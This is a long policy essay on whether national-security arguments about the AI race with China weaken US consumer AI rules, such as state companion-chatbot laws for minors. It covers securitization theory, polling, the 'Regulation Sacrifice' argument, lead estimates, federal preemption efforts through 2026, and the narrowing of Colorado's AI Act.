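Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Yet the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The AI Now Institute had already found signs of resistance to such appeals in President Biden's 2021 order on competition, which rejected the idea that domestic monopolies are the answer to foreign ones. Whether invoking China works seems to depend on what the speaker is asking for.

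### Whether it reaches a companion app

Consumer products may be harder to securitize than military ones. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, calls this differential securitization. He explains it with construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is far away. People who work with a commercial model every day can check a claim that it threatens civilisation against what they have seen it do. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a rival's military AI, so abstract warnings about it meet little resistance. Max expects commercial AI to become easier to securitize if it approaches a decisive military advantage, if security agencies control who can see and work on it, or if rivalry between states has already primed the audience.

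The polling fits this account fairly well. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Of the registered voters, 63% opposed children having AI friends or companions. Asked which harms companies should be liable for, 70% chose convincing a depressed teenager to commit suicide, the same share that chose giving instructions to a terrorist. RAND's researchers note a similar gap between fear of China and experience of its products. Americans worried about Chinese leadership in AI, but they made the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek the most downloaded app in the country's two main app stores.

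Max illustrates a theory but does not test it. The main example also concerns officials who want to prohibit models, whereas the shield claim concerns officials who leave products alone. Leaving products alone takes less persuasion, particularly if legislators treat every such bill as AI legislation. The third premise therefore depends partly on drafting, since a bill that names companion chatbots and minors is harder to treat as part of the race with China than one that covers all AI systems. Some people who want America to win the race see the same weakness. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* that voters would not like to hear that beating China requires removing state safeguards on matters such as child welfare.

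### Six routes to weaker rules

If security framing weakens consumer rules, it has to do so through some legal or administrative step. For the chatbot bill, there are six candidates:

- **Exemption.** A law leaves out systems with security or defence uses, and a company argues that the model behind its chatbot is one of them.
- **Preemption.** Congress overrides state AI laws for the sake of national leadership, and the chatbot law goes with them.
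- **Postponement.** The legislature passes the bill but delays its start so that domestic companies can keep pace.
- **Redirection of regulators.** The agency that would have checked chatbots for risks to minors gets orders to work on cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- **Secrecy.** Officials or companies withhold test results as sensitive, so parents and researchers can't learn how the product behaves.
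- **Immunity from liability.** Legislators protect companies from lawsuits because the country needs them, and the injured teenager's parents cannot sue.

A security argument for federal AI regulation does not have to shield consumer products from state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds the case for federal regulation strongest for the development of AI models and considers national security risks an obvious place for Congress to start, but it thinks universal preemption of state law is probably unnecessary for now. Under this approach, a state could keep its chatbot law.

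Preemption is also unpopular with voters and can hurt candidates who support it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. In an experiment by Toscano and Stone for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI. Candidates gained support if they favoured making companies liable for harm to children. Republicans who favoured limits on state regulation lost support in the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, though not elsewhere. The candidates' positions didn't mention China, so the experiment can't show whether the race argument would have reduced that loss.

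The main objection to the fourth premise is that security framing can also tighten rules on products that the public uses. The clearest American case is the June 2026 export-control directive described in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, after which Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models. A small experiment suggests that the public reacts similarly to foreign products. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage a technology, either AI or electric vehicles, and varied who owned it. Foreign ownership lowered support for encouragement by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation. It's unclear whether rivalry lowered support further, because their table of averages shows less support for a competitor's technology than for a friendly country's, but their regression shows the opposite.

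### The same result from ordinary lobbying

Companies can defeat regulation without pointing to a foreign rival, and did so long before anyone worried about Chinese AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from earlier regulatory fights, in which industries promoted biased research, cast doubt on the risks and insisted there was too little evidence to act. AI companies also have plenty of money for politics. Transformer reports that a super PAC (a group that can spend without limit on elections) launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, and that Meta has set up two of its own.

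General opposition to regulation and the China argument often appear together, which makes their effects hard to separate. TechNet, a network of technology executives, complained in *New Poll* (2025) that many state AI bills were incompatible. The same announcement reported that 76% of voters wanted a single national policy and that 70% were concerned China could win the AI race. If Congress overrode state laws after reading it, nobody could tell which argument had persuaded lawmakers.

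Lobbying may also be the source of the security argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likens the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. If so, the useful question is whether the same lobbyists, with the same money, would have won by talking only about cost.

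Suppose a committee of eleven legislators backs the invented chatbot bill by 7 votes to 4 in January, when industry witnesses talk only about cost and conflicting state laws. In February a Chinese company releases an impressive model, the witnesses start talking about China, and the committee rejects the bill by 6 votes to 5. The shield claim could explain the change, but so could a lobbying campaign that happened to grow in February.

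Public records would help test the lobbying explanation. Flat lobbying spending and no new donations to the two legislators who switched sides would seriously weaken it. The explanation would be more plausible if the same trade association also defeated an identical bill in a neighbouring state without mentioning China.

A comparison with another industry would also help. The legislature might, for example, consider age checks for online betting apps in the same session. Betting companies lobby hard, but legislators have no foreign rival to fear in that industry. If both bills failed, general opposition to regulation would probably be enough to explain it. If only the betting bill passed, security framing would be a more plausible explanation, although the free-speech problems that chatbot rules raise could also account for the difference.

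The hearing would leave evidence of whether securitization had occurred. Legislators who ask how many weeks the tests take, and what a rival could gain in that time, are weighing the security claim in the ordinary way. If they drop those questions after a closed briefing from a security official, or send the bill to the homeland security committee, that looks much more like securitization, because ordinary lobbying would not normally need either step.

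The most direct test would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to three groups and gives all of them a summary of the bill. One group reads nothing else, another also reads that testing will raise costs and delay products, and the last also reads that testing will let China get ahead. Suppose support is 70% in the group with no argument and 58% in the group that reads about cost. If it is 57% in the group that reads about China, the security argument lowers support barely more than an ordinary complaint about regulation does. If it is 45%, the security argument lowers support by 13 points more. America's New Majority Project could not have distinguished these two results, because everyone in its poll considered the China threat and nobody considered cost alone. Researchers could run the same test on legislators with Schiff and Schiff's method, replacing the webinar invitation with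 the bill's summary.

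## The argument that lighter regulation wins the AI race

A legislator who drops the companion chatbot bill may be making a reasonable trade if safety testing would give China an advantage. Otherwise, teenagers lose a protection and the country gains nothing.

### The case for a light touch

JD Vance, the US vice president, gave the best-known version of the argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also argued that restrictions limit competition at home by protecting large companies, which can afford lawyers, from newcomers. He said small firms face endless compliance costs under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that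 some block European users.

Vance also made a security argument, accusing authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces and undermine other countries (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He concluded that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not (The Washington Times, 2025).

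Five months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) turned the speech into policy. It argues that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It therefore tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective.

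R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises Vance's speech as a defence of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may launch new products without approval while the law deals with harms as they appear. The principle has a serious rationale, since early rules are guesses about a technology that changes within months, and they impose burdens immediately while their benefits remain uncertain.

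The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds a reason why early delay might be especially damaging. AI systems that help design better AI systems could turn a small lead into a large one, while discoveries about safety spread to everyone, including those who are behind. A month's delay at the start could then put a competitor far more than a month behind.

The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this kind of reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice. Its adherents believe that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove, so a state should win first and tidy up later. According to Abiri, they have to be right about three things:

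1. A lead gained through speed lasts.
2. Rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri criticizes a more absolute case for lighter regulation than the one the Trump administration put in writing. The White House also wanted the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, invest in biosecurity, and leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

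### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence on the first point comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3%. Thirteen months later the lead was 1.7%, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri says the gap narrowed because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in two years, many developers published their models for anyone to copy, and researchers took their know-how with them when they changed jobs.

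The most recent figure is slightly higher. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and describes the gap as effectively closed.

These percentages are hard to interpret, because they compare Elo ratings, a scale from chess with an arbitrary zero point. The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings behind the latest figure: 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The standard Elo formula converts the 39-point difference into the share of votes that the American model would win:

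$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

Voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. By the same formula, the 9.3% lead in January 2024 meant winning roughly two-thirds of votes, and the 1.7% lead meant winning about 53%. The gap narrowed considerably, but the votes measure which answer people like, and Stanford HAI warns that a high ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

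The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

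In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had "all but erased" the American lead.

The figures suggest that Abiri is right that no particular capability stays exclusive for much more than a year. They also suggest that American companies have usually had a newer one by the time rivals caught up, which defenders of the race can cite.

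But the second half doesn't justify the plan to win first and regulate later, which depends on the lead eventually becoming secure. A country that has to win its lead again every seven months never reaches that point, so the temporary sacrifice becomes permanent. A defender can reply that a constant seven-month lead is valuable in itself. That is coherent, but it is an argument for permanently light rules, which are harder to win support for than a brief suspension.

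There is also little sign that lighter federal rules lengthened the lead. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and CAISI's estimate of the lead fifteen months later is close to Epoch AI's average across the years before and after the revocation. This is weak evidence, because the two organisations used different tests and Biden's order mostly required companies to report information. Still, crediting deregulation with the American lead requires separating its effect from that of the country's far greater computing power and money.

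### Whether rules slow developers down

The race argument usually assumes that the rival has no rules of its own. In January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. His own answer was "Obviously not." But Abiri points out that China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023. A mandatory security assessment delayed the release of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by roughly six months. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies and officials had standardised the paperwork.

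The Ernie Bot case supports Abiri's argument less than he suggests. It shows that Chinese companies also face a regulatory burden, but also that a pre-release review can delay a chatbot by almost as long as the American lead. Whether the review took six months or a few weeks depended on how regulators ran it, so a legislator would need to know how a testing rule is designed before estimating how much delay it would cause.

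Abiri's evidence from other industries has a similar limit. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and increased its funding. Both cases show that improving a review can make it faster, but neither compares review with no review. Even the shorter drug review time is longer than the average American lead in AI. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main spur to growth. He presents it as early evidence about AI rules, but the investors were talking about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

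Abiri includes a case that counts against his argument. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

Vance's complaint that the GDPR protects incumbents is a good argument about competition, but it applies less well to the race with China. If strict rules protect incumbents, they mostly hurt companies that aren't building frontier models. A law can also exempt small firms, as California's SB 53 does. Vance could fairly answer that the next leading laboratory may be a start-up today, but that makes it much harder to estimate how much a rule would reduce the current lead.

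The White House itself says the bottleneck is slow adoption of AI, especially in large established organisations, rather than a shortage of models or tools. It attributes slow adoption to distrust, a complex regulatory landscape, and a lack of clear governance and risk standards. Lighter regulation would address only the regulatory complexity. Fixing the lack of standards requires more of them, and reducing distrust might too.

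### A worked example: six weeks of testing

Suppose an American developer releases a new model every 26 weeks, and a new law requires six weeks of testing before each release. The developer's starting lead is seven months, or about 30 weeks, measured from its release of a model to a Chinese rival's release of an equally good one. All the numbers except the starting lead are invented.

| What happens during testing | Lead after one model | Lead after five models |
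|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps working on the next model | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Work on the next model stops | 24 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Work stops, and the rival loses four weeks per model to its own regulator | 28 weeks | 20 weeks |

In the first row, the law causes one six-week delay that never grows. In the second, it adds six weeks with every model, and the lead disappears after five models, or about three years. In the third, the same law would take about nine years to use up the lead. The tests take equally long in the first two rows, so a legislator who asks only how many weeks they take will miss the more important question of what the developer can do in the meantime.

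The first row is more realistic for a rule about public release, since a company can train its next model while testers examine the current one. Its researchers can also use the finished model internally, so Bostrom's argument about AI that speeds up AI research is much stronger against a rule that requires testing before internal use.

The size of the loss also depends on how fast the frontier moves. On Epoch AI's index, it has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. That is well within the uncertainty for a single model, since Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 runs from 148.8 to 157.2. Progress may have been faster in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months and eight points, which implies progress of two points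 a month, or nearly three points in six weeks.

### What a few months are worth

Third, the Regulation Sacrifice requires that speed bring more security than oversight does. Its defenders draw on an old argument by the political scientist A.F.K. Organski that peace is safest when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. A lead of a few months provides only slight superiority, but in some fields that may be enough.

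Cybersecurity is the best example. Axios reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in April 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, British and American government testers examined it for this kind of ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that, although the model had topped a coding ranking, its cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

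Suppose an American model can find serious flaws in hospital software seven months before any Chinese model can, which gives engineers seven months to repair them. If the repairs take five months, the lead prevents a great deal of damage even if it shrinks by six weeks, but if they take six and a half, losing those six weeks leaves some hospitals exposed. The deadline is real because Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, within eleven days of its release. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the developer's supervision.

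However, the hospitals benefit only if their engineers get the American model before attackers do. If a company releases it to everybody on the first day, the engineers get no head start. To give them one, the company has to restrict the release and choose who may use the model. It could let the engineers start their repairs during a six-week test. Cyber capabilities are therefore a strong reason to want to be ahead, but not a good reason to want releases without oversight.

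Abiri argues more broadly that deregulation harms security in the near, medium and long term. In the near term, he worries mostly about disinformation. He argues that labels recording where an image came from, disclosure duties and liability would all help, but companies have kept their voluntary promises only sporadically. In the medium term, models could help people make biological weapons, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In the long term, a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control.

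He also answers two arguments for racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the abilities that matter strategically. The first is that democracies must get there first to build in their own values. Abiri replies that other governments could steal or copy the system and remove its safeguards. The second is that safety researchers need access to the newest models. Abiri responds with the example of recombinant DNA research, which flourished after biologists paused some experiments and then agreed at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to resume them under strict containment rules.

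Abiri's answer to Bostrom is weaker. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention channelled research towards defence while stigmatising offensive programmes, but a treaty on chemical weapons offers little guidance about a technology that could speed up its own development.

Abiri's evidence on the first point also complicates the third. If capabilities spread within months, American rules cannot keep them from a foreign propaganda unit or a terrorist group for long. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the American frontier. Someone refused help by a regulated American chatbot could download a model like that instead. Abiri accepts that rules in one country are not enough and calls for international coordination, but American legislators have to vote on domestic rules before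 any such agreement exists.

The arguments for racing and for a national testing rule both depend on a few months being valuable. If they aren't, racing for a short lead gains nothing, and the rule delays misuse too briefly to help defenders much.

### Looser safety standards for military AI

Race talk may also damage the military systems it is meant to improve. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies use the supposed arms race to justify lowering safety thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. They contrast this with the Cold War and the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended a limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. He thought that engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let the public and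 its representatives decide how much risk to accept.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies now do both jobs and have loosened established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". Unreliable models then enter defence systems, where they may cause deadly mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. Civilians could also be affected, because military engineering standards can set precedents for civilian ones. But they mean safety-critical civilian systems such as infrastructure, which are very different from companion apps.

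One reply is that a commander has to compare an AI system with the alternative. An imperfect tool may be safer than exhausted analysts working alone, and refusing it puts the commander at a disadvantage if an adversary acts faster. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to distrust averages, but the commander still has to choose between using the tool and doing without it.

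The Cold War is also a less favourable example than they suggest. According to a 2017 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, which Abiri cites, the leaders of the American nuclear programme went ahead with thermonuclear tests without having imagined the danger of fallout, because they feared a failure of deterrence more. This supports the claim that arms races lower safety standards for weapons. But in the same era Starr was proposing numerical limits for civilian reactors, and a government can race to build weapons while still regulating civilian technology strictly.

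### Age checks and frontier models

Most of legislators' proposed rules for companion chatbots apply to the product rather than the underlying model. A company can check users' ages, remind them that they are talking to a machine, and direct someone who mentions suicide to a crisis line without interrupting the training of its next model. In the worked example, such a rule would leave the 30-week lead unchanged after one model or five.

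The rule could still cost a developer money that would have paid for research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer earns 40% of its revenue from consumers and 5% of that from minors. A law that shut out every minor would cost it 2% of its revenue. If research spending and progress both fell by 2%, the company would lose about one week of progress a year. Age checks that kept most teenagers as customers, under safer settings, would cost less. A company that builds companion apps on another developer's model affects frontier research only through the fees it pays.

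Some consumer rules would slow frontier development. A general-purpose chatbot is often the developer's newest model with a chat interface, so a law that barred its release until the developer had proved it harmless to every user would also delay the frontier model. Ernie Bot was a consumer product, and its assessment took six months. Rules on what a company does around a finished model should therefore be distinguished from rules on when it may release the model at all. The hypothetical bill, which requires testing a companion app for risks to minors, would delay only that app.

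While criticising European rules on misinformation in Paris, Vance said that protecting a child from an online predator is very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion. He objected to these rules on grounds of free speech rather than speed, and his objection left room for laws that protect children.

The White House was less careful with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. It recommended a review of the agency's past orders and of all FTC investigations begun under Biden, to ensure that the investigations did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The recommendation does not distinguish frontier models from chatbots, filters or shopping tools, so it extends the race argument to ordinary consumer oversight, where the connection to the frontier is weakest.

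A defender could answer that frontier models are only part of the race. If the country with the largest AI ecosystem wins, popular apps also count because they bring in revenue and spread American technology abroad. This is the best argument for applying the race frame to consumer products, and it would be a reasonable objection to a ban on general-purpose chatbots, but it is much weaker against age checks. The White House singles out health care as slow to adopt AI, and teenagers' use of companion apps does not speed up adoption there. The White House also lists distrust as one cause of slow adoption, and lawsuits over injured children are unlikely to make hospitals or parents more trusting.

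## National leadership as the case for overriding US state laws

American states have written most of the country's rules on consumer AI. Since 2025, federal officials, legislators and companies have repeatedly tried to override those rules in the name of American leadership. Preemption is the clearest test of the shield claim because a single federal statute could disable every state chatbot law at once, and its supporters have had to argue for it in public. Their arguments leave a record of who invoked security, to whom, and with what result.

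The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override state laws by statute. A federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress, and a president cannot do so by order alone.

Two state laws show the consumer protections at stake. California's SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Unlike the hypothetical bill, SB 243 does not require testing before release. Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, protected people such as job applicants and borrowers whom software helps to accept or reject. It required developers and the companies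 that use their systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

Supporters of preemption mix three arguments that justify different federal laws. The patchwork argument is that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow. It applies equally to other products, such as child car seats, and any uniform federal law would address it, even a strict one. The competitiveness argument is that state rules take up American companies' time and money, so only a light federal law would address it. The national security argument, that a hostile country or an attack endangers the United States, can support either lighter or stricter rules.

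### OpenAI's offer

In its March 2025 comments for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership, run by the Commerce Department, in which companies would share access and knowledge with the federal government. In exchange, they would get "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. They could also receive classified intelligence about threats and an easier route to government contracts. Fortune (2025) summed up OpenAI's position as a warning that China would take the lead if the company didn't get its way.

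The company's security argument was more specific than most. The company claimed that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states can enforce their laws more easily against domestic companies than against Chinese ones, and that compliance costs could therefore "hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security". The enforcement gap is real, but it would be just as wide under a federal law, so it counts against regulating American companies at all, not against state laws in particular. The argument is also weaker for consumer products, since a Chinese companion app reaches American teenagers through Apple's and Google's app stores, and American courts have jurisdiction over both companies.

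The 781 bills OpenAI complained about included every kind of AI legislation, but the only preemption it described was of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". Its example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. A companion-chatbot law would have survived under that wording, but an official who remembered only the number would have thought chatbot bills were part of the danger.

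OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. Others also wanted preemption. Just Security compared submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups and listed it among their common themes. The White House's July plan shared the objection to burdensome state rules but left the rules in place, using federal funding to discourage them.

### Two defeats in Congress

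The House of Representatives went much further than OpenAI had asked. On May 22, 2025, it passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes this moratorium as replacing state AI laws, apart from generally applicable ones, with "essentially nothing". Colorado's act and SB 243, which California passed that autumn, would both have been unenforceable until 2035.

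Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, presented the moratorium as a way to stay ahead of China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, along with hundreds of state legislators and public interest organisations, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was a prominent Democratic supporter. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, but then withdrew her support because she thought companies could still exploit children and creators. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

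The vote margin overstates opposition to the ban. Cruz voted to strike it after the compromise collapsed, and a senator could want a single national standard and still reject a ban on state laws that didn't set one. But the China argument did not keep the support of a Republican senator who was worried about children, even after Cruz had made concessions to her.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language in November 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws. They mainly hoped to add it to the annual defence authorization act, which sets military policy. Trump called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up.

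Putting a clause about chatbots and hiring software into a defence bill looks like the quiet kind of securitization that the Paris School studies, in which a consumer question becomes a security matter without much debate. A more practical explanation is that the defence act is one of the few bills Congress passes every year, so legislators attach many unrelated measures to it. The same movement had also used a budget bill in the summer. Republicans later dropped the clause. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some of them had pushed for a compromise that left states free to protect children and prevent fraud.

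### The December 2025 executive order

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He begins by saying that American leadership will promote "national and economic security and dominance" and that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He argues that winning requires freeing companies from cumbersome regulation.

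Trump then makes three objections to state laws, none involving an adversary. He says that fifty regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some laws, such as Colorado's, force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The order uses security to explain why AI matters, but its objections to state laws are about compliance costs, politics and constitutional limits. If Congress passed one strict national law on chatbots, it would end the patchwork but not satisfy Trump, because he wants the standard to be "minimally burdensome" as well as national.

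The order set several things in motion:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose some of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Agencies would also consider whether to make other grants depend on a promise not to enforce such laws.
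- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers would write a bill for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

Trump wrote that a national framework should protect children, and the order forbids his advisers to propose preempting state "child safety protections". But this exemption applies only to the proposed bill. It does not stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law for minors, the commerce secretary from listing one, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. The list must include any law that may force companies "to disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. SB 243 works largely through disclosure, and from July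 2027 it requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A company could therefore argue that SB 243 belongs on the list, though a duty to tell users that they are talking to software is fairly easy to defend in court.

The broadband penalty applies to states on the commerce secretary's list, and the FCC's 90-day deadline starts when the list is published. The list was due on March 11, 2026, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted in late April that the Commerce Department had still not released it.

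The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memo from the attorney general to all employees, repeats Trump's statements about national security and the patchwork of state laws one after the other. The lawyers who received it did not have to be persuaded that state AI laws threaten the country, because the president's policy was now part of their job. Securitization here happened through routine administration and needed no vote.

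### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's was the only state AI law that Trump specifically criticised in his order (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court in Denver to block the law, and on April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case. Brett Shumate, who heads the department's civil division, said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security and must be stopped" (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*).

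The Justice Department argued that the Colorado law violates the Equal Protection Clause because it requires companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. According to Jenner & Block, the complaint did not mention effects on other states, although that was the first legal ground listed in Trump's order. Shumate told the public that the law endangered the nation, but the equal protection claim does not involve security, and a judge could rule for the department without considering China.

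Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on xAI's challenge, according to the law firm Proskauer. On April 27, the court barred enforcement until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14.

Consumers lost a good deal of protection when Colorado replaced its AI law. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the replacement drops the original's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, and limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to. EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that Coloradans cannot sue companies that violate their rights. The remaining provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed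 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), are duties on transparency and documentation, plus rights for consumers when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it.

Colorado's law is the best American example of a consumer AI law that was narrowed while the federal government was calling it a security threat, but it is weak evidence for the shield claim. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces the replacement to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses worried about cost, and many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid the state. Polis signed the original with reservations in 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order. The federal lawsuit may well have hurried legislators, since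 the replacement passed within nine days of its introduction. But the session was also about to end, and cost had been the main complaint from the beginning.

### Federal rules in exchange for state laws

In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in return. According to Biometric Update, the White House proposed in March that states could keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They should not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. This version of the security argument is narrower than the earlier ones and much more reasonable, because foreign intelligence services have far more interest in how American companies train frontier models than in how often a companion app reminds teenagers that it is software.

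In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption in it. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and she wrote that Mythos was the reason. A security argument changed a legislator's position on preemption, but it was different from OpenAI and Cruz's argument that rules help China. Trahan wanted federal rules on the most dangerous models enough to give up some state laws for them.

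Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Trahan on threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" and Obernolte on ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that licensed outside organisations would assess each developer's precautions, and that state attorneys general could help enforce the law.

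In return, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Trahan's office says states could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed, including products built on it, and that product liability claims would survive. Bullock reads the preemption clause more broadly.

| State law | What it covers | Effect of the draft |
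|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | A federal version replaces them |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Preempted |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video | Partly preempted |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices and rights for people subject to automated decisions | Almost certainly preempted, according to Bullock |
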